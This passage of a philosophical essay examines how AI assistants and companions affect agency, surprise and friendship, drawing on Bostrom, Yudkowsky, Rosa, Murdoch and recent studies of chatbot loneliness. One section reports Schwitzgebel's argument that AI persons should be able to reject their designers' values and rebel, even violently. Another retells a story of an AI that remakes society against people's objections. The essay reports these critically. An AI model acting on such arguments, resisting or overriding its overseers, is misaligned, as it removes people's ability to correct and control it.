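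Frankfurt's argument weakens Yudkowsky's claim that Ana's attempt to steer her future was an illusion. She really did the work, and it can still be an achievement. But doing it no longer had practical importance, a loss that Bostrom's artificial purposes are meant to make up for.

### Whether to have a guardian at all

Perry, a psychology researcher, thinks it is a mistake to want a benevolent AI at all, because asking how to make AI look after humanity gives it a moral role that people already have. Perry thinks the wish for such a guardian comes from a fear that humans are too stupid or evil to decide their own future, and that any project based on this premise will tend to reduce their agency. Perry also doubts that anyone could write down human values for an AI to follow, because values depend on circumstances, and people in new surroundings are often surprised by what they want.

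Perry describes an alternative, a diary chatbot. Jimmy comes home miserable after a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks what exactly feels bad, when he has felt this way before, and what those occasions had in common. Over time he learns to see the thought that he is not worth people's time as a habit of mind rather than a fact. The chatbot gives no advice and does not need to know what is good for him.

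This is a helpful picture of what AI could do for agency, but it does not show that every guardian takes away too much of it. A fire brigade protects people without running their lives, and Yudkowsky's stable rules would work similarly. The chatbot is also less neutral than it looks. Perry acknowledges that its trainers would influence it, and Jimmy could come to depend on it, as some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues came to depend on Claude.

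The opposite reply is that delegation can increase agency. People have limited time and attention, and they already rely on accountants, dishwashers and pilots so they can do other things. Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. If Ana hates paperwork and loves music, an assistant that does her taxes gives her more of the life she has chosen. Insisting that she do them herself would protect her agency in one small matter but leave her less time for music.

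Some evidence for this reply comes from CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds*, which describes two economics classes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with the same lectures and exams. One class banned AI, and the other encouraged students to use it under clear rules. Grades were about the same, but the students who used AI were more satisfied and took more part in class. The researchers described this as getting "the same for less". Each group was only one class, so the difference could have had other causes.

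The defence of strong help as delegation is most convincing when the person decides what to hand over, knows roughly what the helper is doing and could take the task back. Ana meets these conditions when she delegates her taxes, but not if her assistant gradually takes over deciding which friends she sees and what she works on, because those decisions determine what she is freeing her time for. This defence also assumes that people spend the time they save on things they care about. Ana might practise the piano, or she might watch undemanding television that her assistant can easily provide.

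### Power that people hold together

People can also lose agency as a group while each keeps control of their own daily life. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI seeks power and every system does what its user asks. Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. Ana might still plan all her evenings while her work and vote counted for less each year. This is a forecast, and citizens could use their existing legal powers, perhaps with AI's help, to prevent it. But they would have to act together while those powers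 still worked, and an assistant that protected only Ana's personal choices would not help them do so. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure a group's power by which shared goals its members could attain together.

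## Whether a good life needs surprise

Wanting an AI to preserve both surprise and agency may seem odd, because people can direct their lives only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. Philosophers' lists of goods also tend to leave surprise out. The usual argument for it is that surprises teach people things, give them hope and keep them interested. If that is the only reason to value surprise, a capable AI could provide those benefits in some other way, and people would lose nothing if the surprises stopped.

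### Pleasant surprises and the pleasure of waiting

Yudkowsky compares two worlds in which the same good things happen to people. In one, they hear about each event long in advance, and in the other they find out when it happens. *[SEQ RERUN] Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*, which summarises his essay, gives the case for the second. News of a distant treat is pleasant once, but the present may then look dull by comparison during the long wait. Yudkowsky also values vague hope, in which someone expects her life to improve without knowing how.

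This argument values surprise for the pleasure it brings, so it would favour the first world if advance notice brought more pleasure. One reader objected that people seem to enjoy holidays more when they plan them ahead. Jeroen Nawijn and colleagues found some support for this in *Vacationers Happier, but Most not Happier After a Holiday* (2010), a study of 1,530 Dutch adults. People with an upcoming holiday were happier than people without one, but after the trip most were no happier than people who had not been away. So travellers were probably not just happier people in general, and much of the benefit may have come from looking forward to the trip.

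Timothy Wilson and colleagues found evidence on the other side in *The Pleasures of Uncertainty* (2005). In one experiment, they gave people a card with a dollar coin attached. Those whose card made the gift harder to explain stayed in a good mood for longer. But when the researchers described the options to other people, most wanted the version with the explanation. An assistant that did what people asked would therefore explain the gift and shorten their good mood.

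People can justifiably expect pleasant surprises, even though nobody with accurate expectations can keep doing better than expected. Suppose Ana knows that her assistant arranges a treat every month, equally likely to be worth 10 points to her or 2. She expects 6, so the treat is 4 points better than expected half the time and 4 points worse the other half. But she can know roughly how good the treats will be and still have no idea what they are, as a reader can trust a good crime writer without guessing the murderer. An honest assistant can keep surprising her in this way for years.

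### Boredom and boringness

In a companion essay, Yudkowsky asks which kinds of repetition ought to bore us. As MinibearRex (2013) summarises it in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, we want to tire of playing one level of a video game over and over, even if the colours change, but not of breathing or thinking. Yudkowsky considers something novel if it contains something to learn that earlier insights do not cover, so a page of random digits does not count, even though it is different every time.

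One reader suspected that this was Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom rather than a human one, since plenty of people are happy to spend years repeating what works. Another pointed to people who love bowling, or who have played the same racing game thousands of times. Defenders replied that a devoted player notices finer details each time, and that a game against friends is never quite the same twice. That may be true, but if the tenth viewing of a film can count as novel, nearly every life already has enough novelty.

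The opposite problem arises when someone has changed what bores him. *Complex Novelty* quotes Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, about digital copies of human minds. One copy, Peer, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. A program he calls his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Before woodwork, he was just as passionate about mathematics. He proved several new results and did not mind that no mathematician would ever hear of them.

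Bostrom uses Peer to distinguish boredom from boringness. Boredom is a feeling, so people who could edit their own minds could get rid of it. Boringness is a property of an activity or a life, and editing the feeling does not change it. Peer is never bored, but Bostrom thinks Peer's life is boring. If he is right, someone can feel perfectly satisfied and still have something wrong with their life. Someone who thinks a good life consists only in satisfying preferences can't easily agree, unless Peer would have objected to the editing beforehand.

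If Peer is not bored by his work, it is hard to say what makes it boring. One reader of *Complex Novelty* could not see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem is better than making yet another table leg. A writer in Philosophy Now argues that people can be bored by things that are meaningful and deeply interesting to them, so boredom is not a reliable sign that something is boring. *Really Boring Art* (Elpidorou and Gibson, 2022) discusses works that succeed partly because they bore their audience, so being boring is not always a defect. In *Book Review*, Alexander imagines a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and ends the day with Jane Austen. His life has few surprises, but nobody thinks it is equivalent to pressing a pleasure button.

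Peer's case is also weaker support for surprise than it first appears. His exoself does surprise him, since he cannot know whether he will love algebra or carpentry next. The problem seems to be that a random program sets his passions regardless of what he has found in the wood or the mathematics, and changing vocations more often would not fix that.

### Surprising Ana and surprising her assistant

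Information theory has a measure of how unexpected an event is, called surprisal:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ P(x)

An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The probability depends on who is making the prediction, so the same evening can astonish Ana even though her assistant fully expected it.

Suppose the assistant secretly arranges for a band that Ana loved at school to play under her window. Ana would have said there was a 1 in 1,024 chance of this happening. The assistant knows the band will play, and is 98% sure that she will cry and then invite the musicians in, which she does.

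| What happens | Who predicts it | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The band plays | Ana | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| The band plays | The assistant | 1 | 0 bits |
| Ana cries and invites them in | The assistant | 98% | 0.03 bits |

After a year of equally unlikely weekly events, Ana has had 520 bits of surprise. If she reacted as predicted every time, her reactions have given the assistant about 1.5 bits. How well Ana can predict the world is therefore separate from how well the AI can predict Ana. A recommender benefits from predicting people well, because predictable people are easier to please, and it can do this while still giving them very surprising evenings.

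Being predictable is not always bad. Ana may like that her mother knows exactly how she will react to a present. The danger grows when whoever predicts her reactions also controls what happens to her. If the assistant knows that one chance meeting would make her take a job in Porto and another would make her stay at home, it can determine her choice by arranging one of those meetings, and she will feel that she decided.

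High surprisal is also a poor target for designers. Baras and Na'aman point out in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that readers had no reason to expect the paper's abstract to contain exactly 190 words, yet nobody finds that surprising. Similarly, the last four digits of a stranger's phone number carry about 13 bits, and Ana does not care what they are. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded artificial agents for encountering things they could not predict, then put a television with random channels in the agents' maze. Exploration slowed sharply because changing channels gave the agents endless reward. An assistant that maximised Ana's surprisal might fill her week with similar noise.

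A well-chosen staged surprise is good enough if surprise matters only for benefits such as learning and sustained interest. Hammerton, reviewing *Deep Utopia*, notes that AI could design challenges to engage people's enhanced abilities. A treasure hunt of this kind could teach Ana a great deal and hold her interest for weeks, even if the AI knew every turn she would take.

But some surprises matter because of what people learn from them. If Ana runs into her friend Tomas by chance and he is delighted, she learns something about him and about her city. If the assistant steered them both to the same corner, she may believe something false. One test is whether she would still value the surprise after learning how it came about. A fake coincidence usually fails this test, while a surprise party passes easily because everyone knows that friends plan such parties, and the planning is part of the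 kindness.

### What nobody arranged

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa gives a reason to care about events that nobody arranged. He begins *The Uncontrollability of the World* (2018) with snow, which people can hope for but cannot make fall on demand. He thinks modern societies try to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and that when they succeed, people lose "resonance". Resonance is a relationship that nobody can force, in which something moves a person, she responds, and the encounter changes her.

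Rosa looks for a middle ground where people can approach a thing without fully controlling it, because something entirely out of reach cannot resonate with anyone either. A pianist, for example, controls her fingers but cannot make a sonata move her tonight. An assistant that could reliably produce a moving evening on request would be doing what Rosa thinks nobody can do. A defender of the assistant could answer that if Ana really is moved and changed, the evening had everything that mattered. Rosa would have to reply that she was responding to the assistant's plan for her while believing she was responding to the world.

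The philosopher Michael Sandel reaches a similar view in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), which opposes the genetic design of children. Parents do not choose their children's traits, and Sandel thinks this teaches them an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. He worries that parents who design a child will lose this openness, even if the child does well. He also connects unpredictability with solidarity. People share risks through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If people could foresee their own health, those who expected to stay well would have less reason to pay in. Accurate AI predictions of each person's health could have this effect.

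However, Sandel approves of curing disease, which is as unbidden as a child's temperament. Being uncontrolled therefore cannot be what makes an event good, and he needs a separate account of health to explain which uncontrolled things people should accept. Rosa faces the same difficulty, since hardly anyone wants cancer to remain uncontrollable.

Rosa and Sandel better explain why a staged surprise can disappoint. The shock matters less than meeting something that does not exist for our benefit, such as weather, a child or a stranger with other plans. If so, surprise is mostly a sign that the world contains such things, rather than a good in itself. An AI cannot supply more of them through more planning, but it can leave some of them alone.

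### Stable rules and open outcomes

Leaving things alone may not reduce Ana's control, because predictable rules can still produce unpredictable events in the stable world that Yudkowsky proposed. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but even players who know exactly what each piece can do don't know how a game will end. There are 197,281 ways to play the first two moves on each side.

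The relation between agency and surprise can be written as

H(S′) = I(A; S′) + H(S′ | A)

where H(S′) is the total uncertainty about what will happen, averaged in bits. I(A; S′) is the part that Ana's action settles, which is her effective empowerment. H(S′ | A) is what remains open after she has acted. Suppose that eight evenings are possible and equally likely.

| Arrangement | Settled by Ana | Still open | Total |
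|---|---|---|---|
| She orders one of the eight exactly | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| The assistant picks one at random | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| She picks one of four places, and an evening there can go two ways | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |

With only eight possible evenings, more surprise means less control. But if an evening in each of the four places could go eight ways, Ana would settle 2 bits by choosing the place and leave 3 open, so she would have more surprise without giving up any control.

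It also matters which facts stay hidden. Yudkowsky complained about a game that shows players every ability they can later earn, and several game designers disagreed with him. Players often regret irreversible choices they made without knowing where they would lead, and one designer called uninformed choices a basic mistake. Another reader said that when other people know your future and refuse to tell you, it feels like losing your agency, not like suspense.

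An assistant can respect these objections by telling Ana whatever bears on a decision she has to make. It should warn her before she spends two years on a course that leads nowhere, but it need not tell her what Tomas has bought for her birthday. Discoveries are a harder case. According to *31 Laws of Fun*, telling people truths they have not yet worked out does not always help them. Ana can settle many of these cases in advance by asking the assistant not to spoil puzzles, films or proofs.

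### Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike

Friends and strangers are less able to surprise Ana if they all get their ideas from the same source. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories, some with no help and others with the option of one or five ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people offered five ideas about 8% more novel than the unaided stories. But the stories by people offered one idea were about 11% more similar to each other than the unaided stories were.

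Other experiments have mostly found the same. In *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), Niklas Holzner and colleagues combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced slightly more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), by Lennart Meincke and colleagues, reanalysed an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

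AI can also narrow the differences between cultures. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with or without AI suggestions. A classifier distinguished the Indian essays from the American ones about 91% of the time without AI and 84% with it, mainly because the Indian writers moved towards American styles.

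Training may be part of the cause. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays written with a basic language model and with one trained on human feedback. Only the model trained on feedback made different people's essays more alike. This would be expected if training on preferences makes slightly more popular ways of writing much more common, though the two models also differed in other ways.

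Design can also reverse this narrowing. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, 2025) asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries for new uses for everyday objects, after showing them a mix of human and AI suggestions. They report that heavy exposure to AI suggestions made the group's ideas more diverse, though not individually more creative. Most of these experiments used short tasks and older models, so they show that AI can narrow what people produce, but not how much it has narrowed culture as a whole.

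Recommenders can have the same mixed effect on what people buy. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar analysed a field experiment with over a million users of a North American retailer in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2019). Recommendations based on other customers' purchases made total sales less diverse, but an individual could still buy a wider range of products, since the new products people try may be the same ones others are buying.

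Some developers therefore build recommenders for serendipity, which usually means unexpected but welcome suggestions. In a survey of more than 3,000 users of the shopping app Taobao, Li Chen and colleagues (2019) found that users were more satisfied with recommendations they considered serendipitous, although their satisfaction may have influenced their answers. Pan Li and colleagues ran a stronger test on the Chinese video platform Youku. Their paper *PURS* (2020) reports that a recommender that estimated each person's appetite for unexpected videos raised the average number of videos watched by over 3%.

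That gain is modest, and it measures videos watched, not how people's lives went. It also required the system to get better at predicting which unfamiliar videos each person would accept. Serendipity of this kind may broaden Ana's tastes, but it doesn't make her less predictable to the system. A simpler alternative would be to show her some things no model chose for her, such as a random shelf of the library, and accept that she will dislike many of them.

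### When most surprises are bad

People who have little money may see this concern for surprise as a luxury, since their own surprises are mostly a broken boiler, a cancelled shift or a letter from the landlord. For *The Financial Diaries* (2017), Jonathan Morduch and Rachel Schneider followed 235 low- and middle-income American households for a year. In about five months of the year, the typical household's income was at least 25% above or below its average. When the researchers asked which mattered more, 77% chose financial stability over moving up the income ladder. An AI that made these households' lives more predictable would help them greatly.

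Limiting the possible loss can make a surprise worth welcoming. Suppose a surprise is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, and a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so a sensible person would avoid it. If insurance limits the loss to 2, the expected value becomes 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the same person has reason to welcome it.

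Protection against disaster can therefore make surprise worth having. Someone with savings can take an unfamiliar job or let a stranger talk her into a trip, because a bad result will not ruin her. An assistant can watch Ana's health and warn her about fraud without also vetting everyone she might meet at a party. When safety and surprise conflict, safety should usually win, because losing a home does serious harm and the case for surprise as a good in itself is weak. But once Ana is secure, removing another small uncertainty protects her very little, and it may keep her from meeting someone she could never have thought to ask for.

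## Whether other people must be independent of our wishes

An assistant that keeps Ana from meeting strangers could instead offer her a companion made to suit her. The companion might have no mind, might exist only because someone designed it around her wishes, and might be unable to refuse her. These features often occur together, but a companion can have one without the others.

| Companion | Has a mind | Exists apart from your wishes | Can refuse you |
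|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot built to please | Probably not | No | No |
| A chatbot trained to turn down some requests | Probably not | No | In its behaviour |
| A conscious partner made to order | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A servant whose master beats him for disobeying | Yes | Yes | Only at great cost |
| An ordinary friend | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Partners without minds

Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement* starts from a joke that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a big improvement for most of humanity. He uses the word for romantic partners with no inner experience, and he thinks a future full of them would be a mistake. He suggests that love may be the most complicated thing people do for fun. It involves kindness, negotiation and sometimes outwitting each other, and sympathy ties two people's feelings together, so that one winces when the other does. Replacing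 human partners with catgirls would make human life much simpler, a change he compares to removing boredom or sympathy.

He accepts that men and women have a real problem. Evolution did not shape them to make each other happy, and what one group wants often doesn't match what the other offers. But he thinks turning to mindless partners would be running away from this problem. He would rather adjust people's behaviour or desires slightly than have them give up on each other.

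One reader objected that the world's best chess player might find a computer, which has no mind, a more interesting opponent than any human. Designers could likewise make a mindless partner as demanding and unpredictable as they wanted. This is a serious problem for an argument based on complexity, because if only complexity mattered, Ana would lose nothing by replacing her friend Tomas with a sufficiently complicated machine.

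A better reason to care whether Ana's companion has a mind is that only a companion with a mind can benefit from what she does. Tomas feels better when she comforts him, but nobody does when she comforts a mindless companion. She then has the experience of helping without helping anyone, much as a user of Nozick's machine has the experience of writing a novel without writing one. A preferentist can agree that this is a loss if Ana wants to help someone, but has no objection if she only wants the feeling. Yudkowsky hopes that humankind will stay together, but admits that he cannot show why this wish should bind people who don't share it.

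### Partners made to order

In a short story from January 2009, Yudkowsky imagines tailored partners who do have minds. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. She is conscious, made of flesh and blood, and five minutes old. A powerful AI has created women like her as ideal partners for men. It has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, where they have ideal partners of their own. Stephen won't be able to reach his wife, Helen, for decades, and the AI predicts that she won't stay faithful that long.

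The AI's creator gave it one wish, that people be happy, and 107 precautions. It must not want to lie or to tamper with anyone's mind. It can predict every argument Stephen will make, and it knows that people would never have wanted it to act this way, but nobody programmed it to care about that. No precaution requires it to stop when people object. It must shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death, which happens almost immediately, but its changes remain.

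The AI therefore understands people's idealised preferences but pursues their felt satisfaction. The rule against tampering with minds gives little protection, because the AI can change what people want by changing who they live with. Stephen still loves Helen when the story ends. After ten years with someone designed to be irresistible, he may no longer love her, even though nobody has touched his brain.

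Many readers defended this outcome because the AI had ended ageing and lethal violence, and because people who were lonely or unhappily married stood to gain a great deal. Several compared the story's world with the present one, or with human extinction, rather than with the best future an AI could provide. One thought the benefits easily outweighed a few decades apart. Another replied that by the time the men and women could travel, they would no longer want to reunite. Yudkowsky suspected some readers of being contrary, but said he would probably swap the present world for the story's, because people are dying now and the survivors would have longer to build a better AI.

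These are good reasons to value long life and safety but weak reasons to value tailored partners, because the AI could have stopped ageing without breaking up Stephen's marriage. One reader defended the partners themselves, asking what could be wrong with the best possible partner if she was conscious and intelligent. Another replied that knowing she had been designed for the purpose would ruin it.

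The problem can't just be that the woman exists because of someone's wishes, since parents often have a child because they want someone to love, and they don't find the child worse company for that reason. But their wish leaves nearly everything about the child open, including whether she will like them, whereas the AI chose the woman's character to suit men like Stephen. A reader suggested designing each pair so that the man was also ideal for the woman. That would be fairer to her, but the AI would still have picked her tastes to fit a man who already existed.

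Tailoring a companion to one person's wishes also harms other people. Helen has done nothing wrong, but she loses her husband to someone no ordinary person could compete with. Tomas would be in the same position if Ana's companion suited her perfectly.

### The power to refuse

Yudkowsky told readers that men sometimes reject these women, but it is less clear whether the women would ever reject a man. Klara, the robot who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, has humanlike intelligence and feelings, but she wants nothing more than to serve a girl called Josie and could hardly imagine refusing her. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that nobody should build anyone like Klara, even though she is happy and makes several people happier.

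Schwitzgebel calls an AI "safe" if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match human goals. A person, in this argument, is anyone with moral standing similar to a human's. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Safe and aligned AI systems cannot reject their designers' values or rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
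3. Therefore, no AI system with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

The second premise rests on the value of self-respect. Everyone agrees that it is bad to ignore the moral worth of other people, and Schwitzgebel thinks it would be odd to make an exception for yourself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then noticed that one of them was you, it would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone deserves no respect.

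The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended happy AI servants by comparing them to people who choose to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel replies with the example of Cam, who has cleaned up in a university cafeteria since the 1980s. Cam likes the work, talks about ideas with the professors and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. He is not servile, since he chose the job for his own reasons. By Schwitzgebel's definitions, a robot with the same attitude would be neither safe nor aligned, because it would quit if its working conditions became bad and would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

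These definitions are demanding. An AI that refused cruel orders and left bad jobs, but never hurt anyone, would be safe in the sense most people care about. Schwitzgebel thinks AI persons should also be ready to revolt, even violently, if people treat them badly enough. That readiness would be very dangerous in a system far more capable than humans, and the paper allows an exception if humanity's survival depended on creating a safe and aligned AI person. A companion's freedom to leave matters more for friendship than its readiness to fight, and is much less dangerous.

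Schwitzgebel's practical rule is not to design AI systems to be safe and aligned unless we know that they lack humanlike moral standing. According to the paper, we should not expect to settle how to tell within twenty years. The rule therefore forbids making the companion Ana might like best, a mind that reliably wants whatever she wants. She may have nobody to befriend unless her companion is a person, and a person must be free to disappoint her.

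### What an agreeable companion cannot give

That argument is about what people would owe a companion. Even someone who rejects it can ask what an agreeable companion could give Ana.

One thing a friend gives is information. Suppose Ana has written her speech for Tomas's wedding and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is good. A friend of hers praises 90% of good speeches and, out of kindness, 30% of bad ones. If the friend praises this one, the chance that it is good rises to

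(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

A companion that praises every speech leaves the chance at 50%. The same applies to affection. Ana learns that Tomas wants to see her when he accepts an invitation he could easily have declined, but she learns nothing when a companion that always says yes accepts one.

Developers could fix part of this by training the companion to criticise bad speeches, and it might even be more honest than her friends. If independence mattered only as a source of honest opinions, a well-made companion would be enough.

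Several philosophers have thought that it matters for other reasons. Iris Murdoch wrote in *The Sublime and the Good* (1959) that love is "the extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real". In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a woman who considers her daughter-in-law common and childish. The woman suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and gradually sees her daughter-in-law, who has not changed, as fresh and spontaneous. Loving her took effort because she was not what her mother-in-law wanted. Ana would seldom have to make this effort with a companion designed to fit her, and might lose the ability to make it for anyone else.

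Murdoch's view is a weaker objection to the woman in Stephen's cell, because she is as real as he is. She has her own views, including a low opinion of the AI that made her. If the AI gave her some traits that Stephen never wished for, he could discover them by paying close attention to her.

G. W. F. Hegel's account of recognition, in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), explains why it matters that she could refuse him. Two people each want the other to acknowledge them as a free being. They fight until one gives in and becomes the other's servant. The winner gets the acknowledgement he demands, but it doesn't satisfy him because it comes from someone he does not regard as free. A companion that could only admire Ana would leave her in the winner's position. The servant, meanwhile, learns and develops through his work while the master comes to depend on him, and the same could fairly be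 said of Ana's assistant and Ana.

Parental love is a good counterexample to the claim that love is valuable only if the lover could withhold it. Many parents could not stop loving their children if they tried, and few children value that love less as a result. But these parents can still say no to a child, disagree with her and want things for themselves. A friend may therefore need the power to refuse particular requests, but not the power to stop caring. AI designers could come closer to meeting this lower standard.

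Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank's *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* (2017) considers whether a robot could meet the standards of love. It identifies three things people want from love: a good match, a partner who values them as the particular person they are, and a steadfast commitment. A good match is the easiest of these for a manufacturer to supply. The other two seem to require a partner with an inner life and some ability to choose, because loyalty that a customer can change in the robot's settings is not much of a commitment.

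John Danaher is more optimistic. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that we can't observe our friends' inner lives directly and trust that they care about us because of how they behave, so we should accept a robot as a friend if it consistently behaves like one. This is hard to refute, but it sets a high standard for behaviour. A companion that never takes offence, has a bad week or cancels dinner to look after someone else fails Danaher's test on behaviour alone. The maker of a companion may also have records of training it to seem fond of customers, which is a kind of evidence we don't have about a human friend.

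### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes an arrangement in which nobody would have to put up with other people's independence. Aligning an AI with many people whose values conflict is difficult, so he suggests not trying to combine their preferences. A superintelligent AI would instead give each person a simulated universe that follows that person's values alone. Each universe would need to be aligned with only one person, without anyone having to compromise.

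This is attractive because a devout person and a hedonist could each live exactly as they thought best, and neither could impose anything on the other. It also avoids asking a majority to decide which minority tastes deserve support.

But many preferences are about other people. If Ana wants dinner with Tomas, she can't have it unless he is in her universe. If he also wants to come, they can share a universe, but then they have to agree on its rules, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. If he doesn't, the AI can disappoint her or make her a copy of him that says yes. A mindless copy would not be Tomas. If the copy were conscious, the AI would have created a person to oblige her. Every populated universe raises this problem, so the proposal may end conflict between existing people by creating a very large number of servants.

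Separation can also spread to people who never wanted it. Suppose five friends would each rather stay together than move to a private universe, as long as at least three of the others stay. If two change their minds and leave, each of the remaining three has only two friends left, so they leave too. Those three end up alone although they wanted the group to continue, and everyone did what they preferred at every step. In Weijers's survey, many more people were willing to enter an experience machine once their families and friends had gone into machines of their own, which suggests that this kind of spread is plausible.

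Someone with no friends has less to lose from an artificial companion. One reader of *Interpersonal Entanglement* asked whether a mindless lover would really be worse than involuntary celibacy. If artificial companions relieve the loneliness of people who have nobody, that is a strong reason to allow them, even if they are a poor substitute for a friend.

### What AI companions do to loneliness

AI companions, apps that provide artificial conversation partners, do seem to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Durham University Business School's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense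 of belonging and self-esteem* describes studies with 1,447 people that link this relief to whether users find the companion attentive and non-judgmental. The Durham researchers still recommend using companions temporarily, for example after moving to a new place.

Relief after a conversation may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 first-term university students. Every day for two weeks, they either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a better mood after talking to it than after journaling. But they were more likely to show care in return when texting a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning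 Li, suspects that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it.

This fits the idea that a friend must have a mind we can help, but the comparison was not quite fair to Sam. The paired students had met briefly in person, and a fellow student can introduce you to other people. The result also comes from a campus, where there are many possible friends.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a longer trial with OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison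 group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers accounted for their levels at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have led to longer conversations. The random assignments are better evidence, and their effects were small and mixed. Among people who chatted for the same amount of time, those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those free to discuss anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

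In a French trial reported in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), half of 12,365 adults held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest were assigned no chatbot and went about their lives as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the others, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. This is the strongest evidence so far that such conversations can cause loneliness. However, a trial this large can detect very small effects, so the direction of the effects alone doesn't show that many people's lives got noticeably worse.

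Year-long studies provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

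*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The estimated effect through lost company is tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 of well-being. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced company or whether people who already had less of it turned to chatbots.

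Even an assistant that nobody treats as a friend may affect friendships. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84% of participants said they mostly used AI for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to socialise. But it is plausible that asking for help contributed to the effect, since asking for a favour is a common way to start a conversation. If Ana's assistant does everything competently, she and Tomas have fewer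 reasons to call each other.

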